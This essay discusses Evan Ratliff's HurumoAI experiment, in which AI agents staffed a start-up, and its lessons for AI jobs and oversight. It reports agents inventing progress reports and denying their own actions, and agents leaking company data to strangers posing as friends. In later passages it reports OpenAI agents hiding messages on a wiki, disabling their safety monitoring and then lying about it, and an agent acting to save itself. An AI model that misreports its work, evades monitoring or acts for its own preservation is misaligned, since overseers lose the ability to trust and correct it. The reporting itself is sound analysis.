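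Ratliff gives the example of a condolence email to someone whose close relative has died. AI might help to write it, but he would want the sender to think about how the bereaved person would feel and whether they would know AI had helped. So even for Ratliff, the sender's preferences can't be the only test. FARSIGHT's interviewer similarly noted that Eric Yuan, the chief executive of Zoom, looks forward to sending a digital twin to meetings while he goes to the beach, but never asks whether his employees want to sit in a meeting with it.

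Gupta had a gentler version of the same idea. He told Ratliff's clone that he would like to make a clone of himself and send it to his mother, who might enjoy talking to it because he is always so busy. He may be right that she would enjoy it, but he would have to ask her.

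## HurumoAI, AI agents sold as employees, and the effect on workers

Ratliff could choose which parts of his work to give to an AI, but for many employees, their employer makes that choice. His second season tested the technology industry's promises to those employers.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, speculated that one person with many AI agents would soon run a billion-dollar company. Marketplace's *What happens when all your coworkers are AI?* (2025) presents HurumoAI as a test of that idea, though it was an indirect one. Ratliff told Clearer Thinking that the founder of such a company would probably be a programmer who used agents to write software and didn't need a head of human resources. He gave HurumoAI one anyway because he wanted to know what agents would be like as colleagues in an ordinary office. He also had human help from Bohacek and, later, an intern.

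Ratliff expects Altman's prediction to come true. In February 2026 he saw no reason why it couldn't happen within months if somebody had the right idea, and he pointed out that Instagram had only a tiny staff when Facebook bought it. HurumoAI had raised no money when he spoke to Scientific American in 2026, but that is weak evidence against the prediction.

Ratliff is less sure why anyone should want it. An AI ethicist reminded him that in the 1950s, building a successful company meant giving thousands of people jobs. He also worries about power concentrating in a few large AI companies. Many start-ups that sell agents add little to the OpenAI or Anthropic models they run on, and either company could put them out of business by launching the same product itself.

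### Why the agents have names

Ratliff gave his agents names, voices and faces because the companies selling agents were already doing it. He saw AI estate agents and AI interior designers on the market, very often with a human name and an implied gender. He told Pioneers of AI that a company selling software to an office needs people there to find it warm and welcoming, and that a name helps. Cursor, the coding tool HurumoAI used, does not have a human name, however.

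Ratliff was uncomfortable choosing ethnicities for his agents because, whichever he picked, he was giving it to something like a servant that had to do whatever he told it. He called this "a trap in every direction".

AI agents imitate people in how they respond, as well as in their names. After a language model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further to respond in a particular way, a stage called post-training. Ratliff argues that developers could use post-training to make something that doesn't pass for a person, but chose not to, partly for commercial reasons. He told FARSIGHT that they had decided to build "human imposters". He is right that this was a choice, though he offers no inside evidence of the companies' motives. Convenience may be part of the reason, since he admits that an agent with a name is easier to talk to all day.

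Companies can sell through invented people without using an AI agent. *A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots* (Dupré, 2026) describes an agency that pitched stories to journalists through publicists who didn't exist, some with AI-generated faces.

Ratliff knew his agents were AI, but he still reacted to them as if they were people. He had hardly yelled at an adult in years, yet he yelled at the agents several times in six months. The agents also avoided awkward situations the way people do. When he suggested that Megan replace Kyle as chief executive, Megan said it didn't want to go behind Kyle's back. If a call became awkward, Megan often claimed to have another meeting and hung up.

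Ratliff suggests calling AI agents bots. "Bot messed up" is fine, he told Pioneers of AI, but "John lied about his spreadsheet" means something completely different. It implies that John knew the truth, meant to hide it and deserves the blame. If a bot messed up, people are more likely to ask who set it up and who should have checked its work. Moody (2026) objects to the word "rogue" on similar grounds in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*. Ratliff doesn't always follow his own advice, and has described HurumoAI as a company full of liars. Calling John a bot wouldn't make the spreadsheet more accurate, but it might stop a manager from trusting it as she would a colleague's.

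### What the agents got done

HurumoAI's product is Sloth Surf, which the agents named. Someone about to waste time on YouTube tells the site what they were going to watch. An agent looks at the videos for them and emails a summary so they can get back to work. Ratliff admits it is a flaw that the summary contains links to the videos. But the app works, and thousands of people were using it by February 2026. The agents wrote the code, although Bohacek helped get the prototype running.

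Kyle was good at research. It could compile a spreadsheet of hundreds of investors who had backed AI companies, write each one a tailored email and send them all within about 15 minutes. Some of the addresses were wrong, and some investors wrote back to ask how Kyle had got their addresses. Ratliff thinks a human assistant would have made similar mistakes, and he doesn't recommend raising money by cold email anyway.

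The agents did worse when a task required them to decide whether something was worth doing. If a stranger emailed a product suggestion, they would start work on it. They gave away company information unless their prompts forbade it, and a stranger could get around the prompt by pretending to be an old friend. An agent that read "remember that trip we took?" would say it did, then talk as if to someone it trusted.

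In one case, an agent's good decision led to a bad one. Ratliff logged into Megan's email from his phone, which triggered a security alert. Megan contacted Kyle about it without being told to, which impressed Ratliff. The two agents then talked by phone, wrongly concluded that there had been a breach, and started telling everyone to change their passwords. A human colleague would probably have asked first whether anyone had just tried to log in.

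They also reported work that nobody had done. One agent phoned Ratliff with an invented report that the company had finished user testing and had 200 users. He roughly estimated that 10 percent of what they told him was made up, but he couldn't tell in advance which 10 percent, so a manager in that position has to check every report. The need to check, along with the conversations that ran until the account was out of credit, explains why he found that tasks requiring continued thought or learning took him longer with the agents than on his own.

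### Julia

Shell Game's *Welcome Aboard* (2026) follows Julia, a human whom HurumoAI hired in the autumn of 2025 to run its social media. She had a one-month contract for 20 hours a week. She knew that her colleagues would be AI agents and that the company recorded its calls for a podcast. She didn't know about Ratliff, who meant to stay in the background for the whole month.

Julia's first call with Megan, her supervisor, went well for 15 minutes, until Megan hung up. When Julia called back, their conversation hadn't yet been added to Megan's memory document, so Megan asked whether she'd had any ideas about social media. Over the next few days, Julia twice said she had sent in work, but Ratliff couldn't find any. She also missed two scheduled calls, and said she missed the first because of a pet emergency. Ratliff began to suspect that she had realized the agents couldn't keep track of anything,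 and he somewhat admired her for it. But he was paying her, so he discussed it with Megan, who fired her by voicemail.

Two weeks later, Megan messaged Julia about a holiday that had already passed and a meeting the next day. Julia replied that Megan had fired her, which Megan denied. Ratliff stepped in, and Julia agreed to come back for three more weeks. Megan told the head of human resources, another agent, about Julia's return, but it had never heard that she'd been gone. It said Julia's work was quite good, though it hadn't seen any of it.

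This time Julia did send a plan of about 400 words. Megan insisted it hadn't arrived, although it was in her inbox, and the head of human resources sent Julia many messages asking how her work was going. Julia published two posts on LinkedIn. She later said she had been keeping up with the account, and Megan called this fantastic, though Ratliff saw no sign of it. He blames the way developers train chatbots to please people, which makes them friendly supervisors who will accept work that was never done.

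Julia's case is less clear evidence than this suggests, because Ratliff was involved in supervising her alongside Megan, her AI boss. He prompted many of Megan's emails, including one that Julia found almost passive-aggressive, and was behind the decision to fire her. He also discovered that he had sometimes emailed her at an address that didn't exist. Julia knew that Megan was an AI but didn't know that a person was sometimes telling it what to write.

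Ratliff never heard her side, because she stopped replying when her contract ended in November and didn't answer when he told her he was documenting everything for Shell Game. In the recordings, she complained to the agents that she had received a document that wouldn't open, that she had little guidance and that nothing changed when she offered ideas. She also wanted to know that she wasn't just training an AI that would use her ideas and then throw her out. Ratliff suspected that she was taking advantage of the agents, but he accepts that he doesn't know whether she was or had given up on a chaotic employer.

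### More than a collection of skills

Ratliff thinks employers misunderstand what a job is if they judge whether AI can replace somebody by listing the skills the job requires and checking which ones AI has. In an interview summarized by UX Magazine, he said that typing words is a small part of being a writer, who also has to get assignments, go out into the world, talk to people and make sense of what they say. He thinks the same is true of nearly every job, including those that people dismiss as low-value.

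Megan could do most of a supervisor's tasks, such as scheduling a call, writing a polite reminder and discussing a social media strategy. But it had no continuing awareness of events, so a missed deadline didn't bother it. People forget things too, but Ratliff points out that organizations have long experience with how people forget and have built checklists and oversight around it. They have no such routines for a supervisor that fires someone and then asks how her work is going.

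Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse* reports a related view from James Manyika of Google, that a task is much easier to automate than a job. However, an employer can cut staff without automating a whole job. A call centre could let software handle the simple calls and keep a third of its staff for the rest. Ratliff's argument is a good reason not to replace a person with an agent, but it doesn't show that the number of jobs won't fall.

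Ratliff concludes that companies should give agents to skilled people as tools instead of hiring the agents as colleagues. He knows plenty of lawyers who get more done with ChatGPT because they can judge what it gives them. A lawyer who files a ChatGPT-written brief without checking it may cite cases that don't exist. He wants a human to oversee whatever agents do, particularly when they deal with other people, and he forecasts disasters for companies that go without this oversight.

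### Better agents and different failures

Ratliff says people always reply that agents will get better. His evidence is already old for this field. He and Bohacek started building in June 2025, and the season ended with Shell Game's *Launch* (2026) on 21 January. A month later he told Clearer Thinking that AI had become far better at writing code but had not fundamentally improved as an employee. He thought an agent able to learn from experience could be transformative. He was more doubtful about giving an agent a sense of self, which might stop it from believing strangers who claimed to know it.

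Self-driving cars also had trouble with rare situations for years, and Ratliff now rides in them without concern. He takes this as a sign of how much work remains elsewhere, since companies spent billions of dollars training cars to handle the unexpected and nobody has done the same for an AI head of human resources. But the cars also show that money and training can overcome this kind of problem. Companies seem likely to make that investment in customer service, which handles a huge number of similar calls.

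By late 2026, agents could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and could work together far better than Kyle and Megan. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow in 88 hours. Ratliff's finding that agents left to themselves produce chaos therefore no longer holds as a general rule. But he had made an exception for "a very discrete problem". A mathematical proof fits that exception because a computer can check whether it is correct, whereas no such check exists for whether an intern is being treated well.

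Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code by October, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This supports Ratliff's case for oversight even in programming, where he thought agents were strongest. It is less reassuring about jobs, because the figure doesn't show how much human time each change took, and one programmer may now be steering work that several used to do.

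Serious failures have also happened, though the best-known so far come from AI developers and testers rather than ordinary companies with AI staff. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Moody describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki to share messages about their tasks. Some posed as its administrator, using an account name that replaced a Latin letter with an identical-looking Cyrillic one. In two other cases, reported in ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so.

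That denial resembles Megan's, but the agents at HurumoAI mostly failed because they lost track of what they were doing. OpenAI's agents caused trouble because they were more skilled and pursued a task too persistently. Better memory would have helped Julia, but it wouldn't have prevented the incidents with OpenAI's agents, so Ratliff's advice to keep a human in charge still applies, even though many of the faults that led him to it are gone.

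Employers have started to notice the risk. Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026) treats a later experiment by the mathematician Hannah Fry, with an agent named Cass, as a warning about bad incentives and a new kind of insider threat. Ratliff's caution also applies to this experiment, since Cass's actions depended partly on Fry's instructions.

### Job losses without good replacements

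Ratliff thinks workers are at risk even though he has a low opinion of agents as colleagues, because a replacement can be bad at the job and still appeal to the person paying for it. He told FARSIGHT that call-centre owners would happily replace all their staff with voice AI as soon as they could, even if it wasn't an ideal substitute. The owner saves on wages straight away, and customers are the first to suffer from the worse service. In 2024 he told Radiolab that companies were already trying to replace people.

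Ratliff doesn't expect everybody to lose their jobs at once. In a first-season episode, made before HurumoAI existed, he imagined AI replacements that neither fade away like a fad nor become so good that society has to confront them. The losses would come as "a series of random riptides" rather than a tsunami. The person next to you disappears, and you hope you won't be next. He considered this the biggest danger, which makes sense because mass job losses would force governments to respond, whereas people who lose their jobs one at a time may each think it was bad luck.

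Some early evidence fits the riptide comparison, though the losses look less random. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used American payroll records to study jobs that AI could affect most, including customer service and software development. Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed ones, while employment among more experienced workers in the same occupations had held steady. If that pattern lasts, the losses will fall mostly on people at the start of their careers. Clara Shih, who left Meta in 2026, now runs a non-profit that helps entry-level workers, according to Platformer. But most of the AI builders interviewed for the same series said that jobs would change but be fine.

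Economists disagree about how AI will affect employment. Kathryn Anne Edwards doubts that AI will create a permanently idle class of Americans, but Platformer's *How to help knowledge workers who lose their jobs to AI* reports that she also thinks the number of jobs it will destroy and create is deeply uncertain.

Job losses from AI are hard to count because companies have reasons to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Working 9 to Hype* (2026) argues that chief executives who do this are drawing attention away from job discrimination and the spread of gig work. The journalist Brian Merchant has interviewed hundreds of workers affected by AI. In *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), he describes bosses using AI as leverage to make work less skilled and less secure. Counts of lost jobs leave out workers who are harmed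 this way but stay employed.

Ratliff also suggests that companies which confidently cut staff often quietly rehire them months later. He gives no figures, but Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is one prominent example. It said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive told Bloomberg that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and that Klarna was recruiting people again. The new recruits would work remotely and log in when needed, an arrangement he compared to Uber.
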